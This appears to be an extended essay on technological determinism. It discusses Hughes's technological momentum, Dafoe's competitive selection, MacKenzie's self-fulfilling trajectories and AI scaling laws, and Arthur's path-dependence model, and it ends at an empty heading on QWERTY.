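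The conclusion may be false even if the long-run pattern is open, because people can make many deliberate choices without choosing their combined result. Drivers who each choose to be on the road can create a traffic jam that none of them chose. Ellul could have accepted the history of the bicycle without changing his mind, since his claim was about techniques as a whole.

None of this makes Ellul right, because determinists still have to explain why choices that could go either way should lead to similar results in the end. Constructivists who want to keep rejecting determinism also need to explain why the long-run results should differ, and more studies of single designs will not explain this.

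### Why scale affects what historians find

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology and found no agreement about determinism. Opinion varied partly by discipline. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Business historians stressed how technology had shaped the modern corporation, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or rejected the machines that managers brought in. But Misa thought the scale of the study mattered more. Authors who studied long periods and whole societies (a "macro" perspective) gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied single firms or inventors (a "micro" perspective) did not, and in his view could not.

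*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) discusses two works that show the difference. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler used examples from about 1850 to 1950 to argue that large-scale, capital-intensive technology prepared the way for the modern corporation, whose managers kept materials flowing from one stage of production to the next. Hughes thought this tended towards determinism. Hughes's own biography of the American inventor Elmer Sperry covers part of the same period, but in it firms often reject new technology. Sperry seldom found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had already invested, so he repeatedly had to create a business to make and sell what he had invented.

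Accounts of small-scale design disputes are compatible with accounts of long-run technological change. Many manufacturers may refuse an invention even as the firms that accept such inventions come to dominate their industries over several decades. A historian will notice the refusals when reading one inventor's papers and the firms' eventual dominance when comparing 1850 with 1950.

Misa found a pattern in what authors wrote, but the pattern is not evidence of whether they were right. Historians who already think technology is powerful may prefer to write about long periods. He also went too far in saying that small-scale studies cannot give machines a causal role, as Hughes's account of Sperry's gyrocompass shows. Nineteenth-century shipbuilders had replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors, and the resulting magnetic fields disturbed the ship's compass. Guns could also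 fire farther, so a small error in direction mattered more. Sperry and other inventors responded with a compass that relied on the Earth's rotation instead of its magnetism. Earlier technical changes therefore helped to cause a later one within the life of one man. Misa's claim is more plausible if it concerns technology as a general force in history, since a study of one invention could not detect such a force.

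Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, quotes Misa's explanation for the pattern, which is that large-scale theories tend to "impute rationality on actors' behalfs" and to look for order, whereas small-scale studies bring out "historical contingency and variety of experience". Brey replies that large-scale theories often have these faults but need not, since a large structure can constrain people without determining what they do. He also distinguishes size from abstraction. "The modern self" is more abstract than a protest march but smaller, because a march contains many selves. An electricity grid is large but concrete. Some long-run histories may therefore seem determinist because they discuss technology in general, and a historian can avoid this by following one large system in detail.

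In a chapter for *Does Technology Drive History?*, Misa proposed that researchers work at a level between the single firm and the whole society. William Cronon's history of Chicago, *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), shows what they might find there, although Cronon did not write it for this purpose. Railways gave Midwestern farmers access to eastern cities, but moving grain in bulk also required elevators along the lines, a grading system, and a futures market. Entrepreneurs created all of these to make a profit. A study of one farm would miss these institutions, and so would a general statement that railways transformed the Midwest.

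Misa returned to the problem in *Findings follow framings* (2009), asking what scholars can say about technology when methods that work at different scales give contradictory results. He suggested that they study the same change at several scales. This is sensible advice, but scholars would still need a theory of how small choices combine, and Hughes and Dafoe each proposed one.

### Technological momentum

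Hughes developed his theory in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification between 1880 and 1930. He was sympathetic to constructivism. *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (The New Atlantis, 2014) recounts that he joined Bijker and Pinch in urging scholars to see technology as both shaped by the wider social world and shaping it.

Hughes's unit of analysis is the system, which for electricity includes banks, regulators and engineering schools as well as generators and wires. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises the overlapping phases he described. Someone invents a device and finds engineers and investors to develop it. Others carry it to new places, where the system grows. As it grows, some component falls behind and holds back the rest, which Hughes called a reverse salient. Inventors concentrate on that component, as Sperry did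 on the ship's compass. The system eventually acquires what Hughes called momentum, and it also takes on a local style.

Much about electric power was undecided in its early years. Edison built his business on direct current, but the industry later adopted alternating current. Local politics also affected what engineers could build. Chicago had a few large power stations in the city centre and Paris had a few along the Seine on its outskirts, while London had many small ones scattered across the city.

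Once a system is large, many people have reasons to keep it as it is. Engineers have learned its problems, factories have bought specialised machinery to supply it, and banks have lent money that will be repaid only if it keeps operating. Its managers also have reasons to expand it. According to *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept on Andrew Feenberg's website, electricity companies are more efficient when they serve a wide area where demand varies through the day. Large companies also buy their suppliers and try to control the unions to protect themselves against interruptions.

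In Hughes's theory, a system is open to change when young but becomes resistant as it grows large. This would explain why constructivists, who mostly studied the early years of technologies, found so much openness. Bijker's account of the fluorescent lamp, for example, covers only a short time after its release. The theory also implies that, even for a single technology, an open choice of designs early on does not guarantee that later development stays open. People in 1885 may have been free to choose between alternating and direct current, while their grandchildren may have had no comparable choice.

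The word "momentum" is misleading in one respect, because a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, while a power system operates only as long as people buy electricity, mend the lines and lend money. Hughes thought only an upheaval as large as a war could disrupt a big system's momentum. Sovacool and colleagues describe how systems such as French railways, American electric streetcars and British coal lost ground to alternatives. They cite Richard Hirsh's argument that social and regulatory movements, combined with technical change, can significantly alter a system's momentum.

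Researchers may also have overestimated momentum because of the periods they studied. Geels observed in *Transformations of large technical systems* that most research on such systems follows them from their emergence until they gain momentum, and then stops. A historian who stops there will not find out how often people overcome that momentum.

Momentum preserves earlier choices, good or bad. It can explain why London kept its small power stations for a long time, but not why London and Chicago should ever come to resemble each other. Something has to favour one choice over another for the two cities to converge.

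### Dafoe's competitive mechanism

Dafoe argued in 2015 that constructivists and determinists can both be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. Personalities, customs and bargains may settle what one firm builds in one decade. Across many societies and several centuries, some of the resulting differences between technologies may disappear because the technologies have different consequences.

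Dafoe called his explanation military-economic adaptationism. States compete for security and territory, and firms compete for customers and capital. When a technology makes competitors stronger or richer, those that decline it lose ground and eventually are conquered, go bankrupt or copy their rivals. After enough time, nearly all the remaining competitors use the technology, even if most would have preferred a world without it. Unlike Ellul, Dafoe did not need people everywhere to be willing to adopt new techniques, because on his account the unwilling lose influence over what happens next.

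Dafoe presented this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which people produce variations and the environment favours some over others. He thought constructivist theories could also be special cases, presumably ones in which selection depends mostly on taste, custom or law.

### Illustration: how a growth advantage spreads

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong and how slow this mechanism can be. Suppose that farms using a certain practice produce 1 per cent of a region's output, and that their output grows 5 per cent a year relative to that of other farms. Suppose also that no farmer switches practices, so the practice spreads only because the farms that use it expand.

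At the start, these farms produce one unit of output for every 99 from the rest. This ratio grows by 5 per cent a year, so after *t* years it is (1/99) × 1.05^*t*. The practice accounts for half of all output when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 years. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it takes ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 460 years.

| Starting share of output | Years to reach half, 5 per cent advantage | Years to reach half, 1 per cent advantage |
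|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 45 | 220 |
| 1 per cent | 94 | 460 |
| 0.1 per cent | 142 | 690 |
| None | Never | Never |

Suppose that farms producing 10 per cent of the region's output consider adopting the practice, which gives them the 5 per cent advantage. If they all adopt it, it reaches half of the region's output in 45 years. If farms producing 90 per cent of that initial output refuse, it takes 94 years, and if farms producing 99 per cent of it refuse, it takes 142. Each tenfold reduction in the number of adopters adds about fifty years. Refusals delay the result but do not prevent it unless every farm refuses.

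Real farmers would often copy a successful neighbour, which would spread the practice faster. But the calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts, and laws, prices and rival practices could change many times over 460 years. If a 1 per cent advantage disappeared after fifty years, the practice's share would have risen only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect large and lasting advantages to prevail, but not small ones.

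### When competition does not decide

Competition may also be too weak to do much harm to those who decline a useful technology. London's scattered power stations hampered its industry while Chicago's industrial output was growing rapidly. But a great city can remain one despite decades of inefficient electricity supply, so London faced much less pressure to change than a firm close to bankruptcy would.

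War can be a harsher test, but it is less frequent and its results are hard to interpret. In 1066 the Anglo-Saxons, who still fought on foot, lost England to an invader with mounted knights. One defeat cannot show how much the horses contributed, especially since the English army had recently fought another battle in the north, even though the case seems to fit Dafoe's mechanism very well. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warned that military historians can fall into determinist explanations without noticing, though he thought their attention to tactics, leadership and soldiers' experience sometimes protects them.

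Competitors can also agree to hold back. In the illustration, only a universal refusal stopped the practice, because the farms that refused did nothing else. If they could impose a penalty that cancelled the 5 per cent advantage, the practice would stay at 1 per cent of output however many farmers wanted to use it. To penalise the users, they would have to find out who they were. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, and the treaty lasted until the Americans withdrew thirty years later. Each side could use satellites to look for the other's radars and launch sites. The Soviet Union also signed a convention against biological weapons in 1972, but then secretly ran a large programme to develop them in laboratories that were much harder to identify from above. Whether rivals can restrain one another, as some people hope AI developers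 will, depends heavily on how easily they can detect cheating.

A different problem is that an explanation becomes circular if it says a technology spread because it was advantageous, when the only evidence of the advantage is that the technology spread. This is a difficulty more for the historian than for the mechanism, because a farm that stumbled on a better practice would expand whether or not anyone understood why. But Dafoe's theory can predict or explain a particular outcome only if someone can identify the advantage independently of the technology's spread.

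Historians can sometimes compare the performance of two technologies without knowing which one people chose. Lynn White argued that horses displaced oxen on many medieval farms after the introduction of a new harness and the nailed shoe. As Hughes recounts, White cited modern experiments in which a horse delivered 50 percent more power than an ox and could work one or two hours longer each day. This comparison is incomplete, because the horse's advantage also depended on the cost of its feed, which fell when farmers grew oats in a new three-field rotation. A historian who measured only pulling power would have expected horses to replace oxen even where oats were too expensive.

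Competition also does not determine which design survives when several do equally well. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin argued in 1985 that mass production was not the only way to industrialise. They accepted that machinery had doomed the handloom weavers, but they thought skilled workers making small batches could have competed with mass production in glass, silk, watches and metalworking. Philip Scranton later found that American factories went on making locomotives, specialised tools, jewellery and furniture in this way until at least the 1960s. Although competition eliminated handloom weaving, both small-batch and mass production survived in much of the rest of industry. If a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, an early accident may even determine which of two equally good designs prevails.

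Different surroundings can also favour different designs. In *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949), Louis Hunter explained how geography made Mississippi steamboats differ in technical details from those on eastern rivers and coasts. Hughes took this as evidence against determinism, since there was no single best way to build a steamboat. This is a good argument against determinism about design details, but it doesn't settle whether steam power itself would have spread on any navigable river where merchants competed to move goods.

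### Who decides what counts as an advantage

Constructivists' more fundamental reply to Dafoe is that people negotiate what counts as an advantage. A machine that saves labour is worth more where wages are high, and wages depend partly on laws and unions. A factory that pollutes a river has lower costs only if nobody makes it pay for the damage. Even a cost comparison can result from bargaining, as it did for fluorescent lighting. On this view, the competition Dafoe describes is itself a social arrangement, and an explanation that begins with it leaves out the negotiations that shaped it.

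Much of this is right. If competition selects technologies, whoever sets the terms of competition has more influence over the long run than whoever chooses a particular design, so those terms are worth studying. Constructivists have been slow to examine them because they have concentrated on disputes over designs. Brey pointed out, for example, that constructivists would need an account of masculine culture in Victorian England to explain why certain men were attracted to the high-wheeled bicycle. A similar study of patents, credit or tariffs would help explain which firms survived.

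But individuals usually cannot change terms that people negotiated collectively. A factory owner who cannot pay his creditors will not save his firm by reinterpreting his accounts. Negotiation has even less effect in war, since an army that has lost a battle cannot recover its territory by redefining victory. The reply therefore does not remove the pressure Dafoe described, although it identifies people who might be able to change it.

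Their ability to do so again depends on scale. A legislature can make every factory in a country pay for its pollution, so that no factory loses ground to a domestic rival by being clean. Foreign factories may still undercut them unless the government also taxes imports or reaches an agreement with other governments. No legislature has authority over competing states, so states can change the terms of military competition only by agreeing with one another and checking that the agreement holds. If they cannot do this, the development of weapons as a whole may remain outside anyone's deliberate control, even if each state debates and chooses its own weapons freely.

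## Technological trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies

Competition is one explanation for why a technology may keep improving in the same direction for decades. In the 1970s and 1980s, several economists offered another, based on how engineers look for improvements. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms cannot compare every possible design and choose the most profitable, so they follow routines and search close to what already works. An aircraft company, for example, changes a few elements of its last successful design and works on the remaining problems. Each search starts from the last result, and many small steps can add up to a steady path. Nelson and Winter called such a path a "natural trajectory" and gave the mechanisation of manual work as one example.

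Giovanni Dosi (1982) compared this process to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of normal science. In Dosi's account, engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, a model of which problems matter and how to solve them, and a trajectory is the progress they make within it. Dosi thought economic and social conditions help select the paradigm. But once engineers have established a path, he wrote, it shows "a momentum of its own".

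MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, accepted that these patterns exist but rejected the idea that they have momentum of their own. He pointed out that "natural" can mean what people do as a matter of course, or what happens according to nature. Physical forces alone determine the path of a thrown stone, and anyone who pictures technology this way will not ask why a trend continues. He proposed that a technological trajectory is an institution, rather like money, which works only while enough people believe it will keep working. A trajectory persists because people expect it to, plan accordingly and acquire a stake in its continuing.

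MacKenzie's clearest evidence came from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him that new components would make it roughly four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The expectation also limited what designers attempted, because a faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers paid more than $20 million.

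The process forms a loop:

1. Engineers, managers and investors expect a certain rate of improvement.
2. They set targets and budgets to match it, partly because they think their competitors will.
3. The work produces roughly the improvement they expected.
4. They take the result as evidence that the expectation was sound, and plan the next round on the same basis.

Sales help sustain the loop. Cray Research, the best-known supercomputer company, set its research budget at 15 per cent of revenue, so customers who bought one fast machine helped fund the development of the next.

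### Missile accuracy

MacKenzie had developed his argument in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how ballistic missiles find their targets. Most rely on inertial guidance, in which onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's motion and a computer works out its position without any outside signal. American missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s, and MacKenzie argued that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

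Not everyone wanted more accurate missiles. A missile aimed at a city can miss by a mile and still destroy much of it, but one aimed at an underground missile silo has to land very close. Air Force planners who hoped to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground therefore had reason to pay for accuracy. They had an ally in Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology specialised in better gyroscopes. The Navy initially cared less, because it had designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, for retaliation against cities. Some members of Congress opposed greater accuracy altogether, because the Soviet Union might take it as preparation for a first strike. The Navy nevertheless came to want accuracy too, and Graham Spinardi's history of its missiles follows them from Polaris to Trident II, which the Navy deployed in 1990 and which could threaten silos.

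The Air Force also gave up radio guidance, an alternative to inertial guidance. Its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, originally received steering corrections by radio from the ground. Radio guidance was accurate enough, but an enemy might jam the signal or destroy the stations. The Air Force preferred inertial guidance mainly because of these risks, not because of accuracy, and then spent decades making it more accurate.

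MacKenzie thought that expectations helped missiles become more accurate by weakening the opposition. People who considered accurate missiles dangerous often assumed that no arms control agreement could stop accuracy from improving, so they did not try. This is plausible, since governments could have limited flight tests, which engineers need to find errors. But some opponents did try, and the programmes went ahead, so it is hard to say how much difference a less fatalistic opposition would have made. Civil aviation is better evidence that the trend was not natural. Airlines also bought inertial navigators, but an error of about a mile for each hour of flight was good enough for them, and manufacturers worked mainly on making the equipment cheaper and more reliable.

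### Moore's law and the industry roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. Dosi described Moore's law as almost a natural law of the industry. MacKenzie called it "a belief that has become self-fulfilling", because chip makers used it to guide their technical and investment decisions. By the mid-1990s a leading chip factory cost around $1 billion, an expense that firms justified partly by the law. MacKenzie complained that many scholars had studied the effects of cheap chips but hardly anyone had published research on what sustained the trend.

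The industry soon turned the forecast into something much closer to a schedule. In the early 1990s the American chip makers' trade association began publishing roadmaps that listed the feature sizes chips would need in each coming generation and the year firms would need them. The roadmaps also set out what this implied for lithography (the printing of circuits with light), materials and testing. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in production, which showed researchers where to concentrate. An international version ran until 2016.

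A roadmap is useful because no chip maker can advance alone. A factory for smaller circuits needs new lithography machines, and the supplier will develop them only if it expects customers to be ready. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, Dutch scholars of technology, described in 1998 how a promise can become a requirement. Engineers promise a result to win support. When sponsors accept the promise and put it on an agenda, the engineers have to deliver it, and other people begin to plan as though they will. If a lithography company's customers had a roadmap for 2001, the company had to meet that date or risk losing them, even if it had never promised anything for that year.

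### Self-fulfilling and merely accurate forecasts

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. A forecast may influence people and come true without having caused what it predicted, so to identify a self-fulfilling prophecy, a historian has to ask whether a different expectation would also have confirmed itself.

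Suppose each percentage point of yearly improvement in a machine costs $10 million in research (the numbers here are invented). If the industry expects 40 per cent a year, its firms spend $400 million and get 40 per cent. If it expects 10 per cent, they spend $100 million and get 10 per cent. After five years the machine is 5.4 times as good in the first case and 1.6 times as good in the second, but the forecasts are correct in both. The table compares this industry with two others.

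| What determines the yearly gain | Gain if people expect 40 per cent | Gain if people expect 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alone | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Causes unaffected by the forecast | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Spending, up to a physical limit of 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |

When a forecast of 40 per cent is followed by a gain of 40 per cent, neither historians nor the people involved can tell whether spending produced the gain or whether it would have happened anyway. King and Mertens note that self-fulfilling prophecies give no error signal, so an industry that expects too little may never discover that it could have done better.

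The ETA10 partly passes the test. If its designer had expected only a fivefold gain, he could have met his target with fewer processors, so a lower expectation might well have been self-fulfilling. If he had expected a hundredfold gain, the new chips would still have given him a factor of four, and he would have needed to get the remaining factor of 25 from parallel processors, which was a far harder problem.

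Chip makers changed their forecasts several times. In 1975 Moore slowed his predicted rate from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, partly because he thought engineers had nearly run out of ways to reduce wasted space on a chip. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. MacKenzie understates this change when he remarks that the law had held with at most a gradual increase in the doubling time. If belief alone had set the pace, the industry could have kept to the original rate.

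A forecast that was too slow also failed to fulfil itself. The American roadmap of 1994 scheduled features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, but the 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999 because firms were moving faster than planned. Each firm had a reason to beat a date that its rivals could see. The roadmap probably still affected the pace by giving firms a target to beat and helping suppliers prepare.

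MacKenzie's claim that the trend had no momentum of its own has stronger support. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The trend lasted only because firms kept increasing their effort, and they would have had much less reason to do so if they had expected the trend to end.

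### Prophecies that failed

Belief and investment do not always sustain a trajectory. MacKenzie mentions the widespread belief in the 1960s that airliners would keep getting faster, as they had for decades. Britain and France acted on this belief and built Concorde, which entered service in 1976 and flew at twice the speed of sound. It used a lot of fuel per passenger, and many countries banned it from flying supersonically over land because of the noise. Only fourteen ever flew for airlines, and most passengers still travel at roughly the speed of early 1960s jets.

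Chip makers had a similar disappointment while Moore's law still held. Around 2000, Intel expected the clock speed of its processors, the number of steps they take each second, to reach about 10 gigahertz within a decade or so. It had the money, skilled engineers and long record of success to justify its confidence. But the Pentium 4 produced too much heat to reach 4 gigahertz, and in 2004 Intel cancelled the chip's planned successor. The number of components on a chip kept rising. Much the same people had expected both trends to continue, so expectation cannot explain why only one did.

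Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips would have run too hot. Concorde could fly, but physics made supersonic flight expensive, and governments and passengers decided that the speed was not worth the cost and noise. MacKenzie allowed for both kinds of failure, since he wrote that expectations can fail for physical or social reasons. His thesis is therefore best read as a claim about technologies that can still improve. Expectations can affect how fast and in what direction engineers improve them, but not how much improvement is possible.

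### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If a trajectory is an institution, people might be able to let it lapse. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. From the historical record and interviews with designers, they concluded that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the kind of unwritten skill that Collins described in physicists. If the laboratories stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when the last designers died. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in a qualified sense, and recreating them would be closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

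The Soviet bomb illustrates the argument and a difficulty with it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until August 1949. The delay might show how little a document can convey, but Soviet engineers also had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

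An American experiment in the 1960s counts more directly against the argument. The Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about designing nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. They did so within about three years. But they only had to design a weapon on paper, not cast plutonium or machine the parts. Manufacturing skills do seem easy to lose. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to make a classified warhead material called Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who understood it had left.

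MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion holds if readers take the qualification seriously. Abandoning the institutions would make nuclear weapons slower and more expensive to produce, but people would still know that they are possible, which the builders of the first bomb had to find out. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats disarmament as unmaking a whole system, including its materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons, as well as losing tacit knowledge. The argument also does not explain how to persuade rival states to dismantle that system together.

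### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence may also help bring about what they predict. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who think that continued development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about how technology changes over long periods, a question that expertise in computing cannot settle. Many transformationalists have taken Moore's law as their model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended its exponential growth to technology in general, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of "Moore's Law for everything".

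Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first. In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already given competition as one of his reasons for expecting superhuman machines, because he thought people would do anything to gain such an advantage. This competition depends unusually heavily on expectation. A company can enter a race for a machine that nobody has built, and its rivals may respond to its spending before they know whether the machine is possible, whereas a farm that declines a better practice loses ground to neighbours already using it.

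The argument shows how belief could hasten advanced AI, but a race to build it would still fail if it were impossible. The argument also does not show that the transformationalists are wrong, since people can be right about a technology and speed it up by saying so. Sceptical forecasts can be wrong too. Fisher and Severini report that Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a curve in 2005 that suggested internet use would level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

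Scaling laws, a more precise case, describe how a model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as developers use more computation to train it. In simplified form, *L* = *kC*^(−*a*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *a* is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

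Recent work describes AI scaling laws in terms similar to MacKenzie's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls them both a scientific explanation of progress and "a managerial rationale for continued investment". *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares them with Moore's law, which it treats as a lasting engineering expectation around which firms organised investment. It argues that developers can keep scaling only if they repeatedly double the efficiency with which they turn resources into useful computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that scaling laws have informed major investment decisions.

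But the same report gives a good reason to doubt that belief produces the laws. The relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, which suggests that it reflects how neural networks learn. Moore's law includes a date, so whether it comes true depends on how much firms spend by then, whereas a scaling law predicts only what a given amount of computation will achieve. If investors had lost faith and paid for a tenth as much computation, developers would have trained worse models, but the results should still have fallen on the same curve. Investors' expectations can therefore affect how quickly developers move along the curve, and probably have, but they don't determine its shape.

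The curve also does not guarantee that anyone will find the models worth their cost. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws. The report warns that the laws might break down at larger amounts of computation and data than developers have tried. Progress from scaling would then slow even if investors stayed confident, but it could slow just as much if they lost confidence while the laws still held.

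## Path dependence and increasing returns in economics

A technology can become hard to replace even if nobody planned or predicted that it would last. In the 1980s the Stanford economists Paul David and Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. They argued that competition between such technologies is often path dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

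### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard reads QWERTYUIOP. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. If a bar jammed at the printing point, the machine printed the same letter over and over until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce these jams. In 1873 his financial backer, James Densmore, placed the machine with the gun maker Remington, whose mechanics finished the layout.

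QWERTY's position was weak at first. The typewriter cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer had no typebars to clash. They used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters, enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

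David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's layout from the start. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Typists could not easily unlearn their skill, whereas manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could leave for another firm.

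David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included wartime US Navy experiments with the keyboard August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s. According to David, typists who retrained on it repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work. He admitted that a single story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

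### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described the process mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time and each chooses once. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. An observer knows all this but does not know the order in which they will arrive. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, the payoffs are:

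| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| Type S | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

*a*R is greater than *b*R, and *b*S is greater than *a*S. The terms *r* and *s* measure how much each earlier adoption adds, and both are positive under increasing returns.

An S-type adopter switches to A when *a*S + *s* × *n*A is greater than *b*S + *s* × *n*B. Rearranging this gives *n*A − *n*B > (*b*S − *a*S)/*s*, so A's lead must exceed the strength of her preference for B divided by the value she gets from each earlier adoption. By the same reasoning, an R-type switches to B when B's lead exceeds (*a*R − *b*R)/*r*.

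Suppose each type prefers its own technology by 2 units and each earlier adoption adds 0.5. The switching point is then a lead of 2/0.5 = 4 adopters. If A has 9 adopters and B has 5, an S-type, who prefers B, gets 4.5 from A and 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 from B. If she keeps to her natural preference when the payoffs are equal, she chooses B. With one more adopter, A would give her 5, and she would choose it.

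Until one technology leads by 5, each new adopter is equally likely to be an R-type, who raises A's lead by one, or an S-type, who lowers it by one, so the lead is a random walk. Once either technology leads by 5, every later adopter chooses it, and the market is locked in.

If the lead is *d*, the next adoption changes its square to (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)² with equal probability. The average of these is *d*² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adoption on average. It starts at 0 and is 25 when the market locks in, so lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. The two technologies are equally likely to win from an even start. If A already leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 5)/10, and lock-in takes another 25 − *d*² adoptions on average.

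| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 25 |
| 1 | 60 per cent | 24 |
| 3 | 80 per cent | 16 |
| 5 | 100 per cent | 0 |

A single R-type who happens to arrive first raises A's chances from 50 to 60 per cent. After A has locked in, even a hundred S-types in a row would all choose A. The outcome is therefore unpredictable early on and rigid later. To get the next S-type to choose B, a government would have to pay her slightly more than 0.5 units when A leads by 5, but more than 48 when A leads by 100.

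Arthur also proved that an inferior technology can win even when chance plays no part. Suppose all adopters are alike, and technology A gives them 10 units plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption, while B gives 8 plus 0.5 for each. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else. After fifty adoptions, A is worth 15 to the next person. B would have been worth 33 if those fifty people had chosen it, but it is still worth only 8, so nobody has a reason to go first. A would win every time, so increasing returns can produce a bad outcome that does not depend on the order of events.

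All of this shows what can happen, but not how often. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary, cites the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder as cases in which the market locked in an inferior technology. The model cannot establish whether this is true.

### What the model assumes

In Arthur's model, adopters cannot delay their choice until they see which technology wins, and later adoptions do not affect the value of what they have bought. These assumptions suit machines that improve as manufacturers gain experience, because a buyer gets the version available that day. They suit keyboards less well, because a typist's skill gains value when more offices later buy matching machines, so she has to guess what others will do. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the paper,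 Arthur (1989) noted that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely.

Arthur also assumed that adoption keeps adding value indefinitely. In the example, if neither technology could gain more than 1.5 units from adoption, a preference of 2 units would always outweigh the gain and both technologies would survive. With diminishing returns, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to share the market for similar reasons.

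The assumption most open to dispute is that nobody owns the technologies. In the example where B is better in the long run, a company that owned B could give it away to the first few adopters and recover its losses later. Arthur excluded such strategies on purpose, so his results apply best to standards and methods that anyone may use.

### Whether QWERTY was the wrong system

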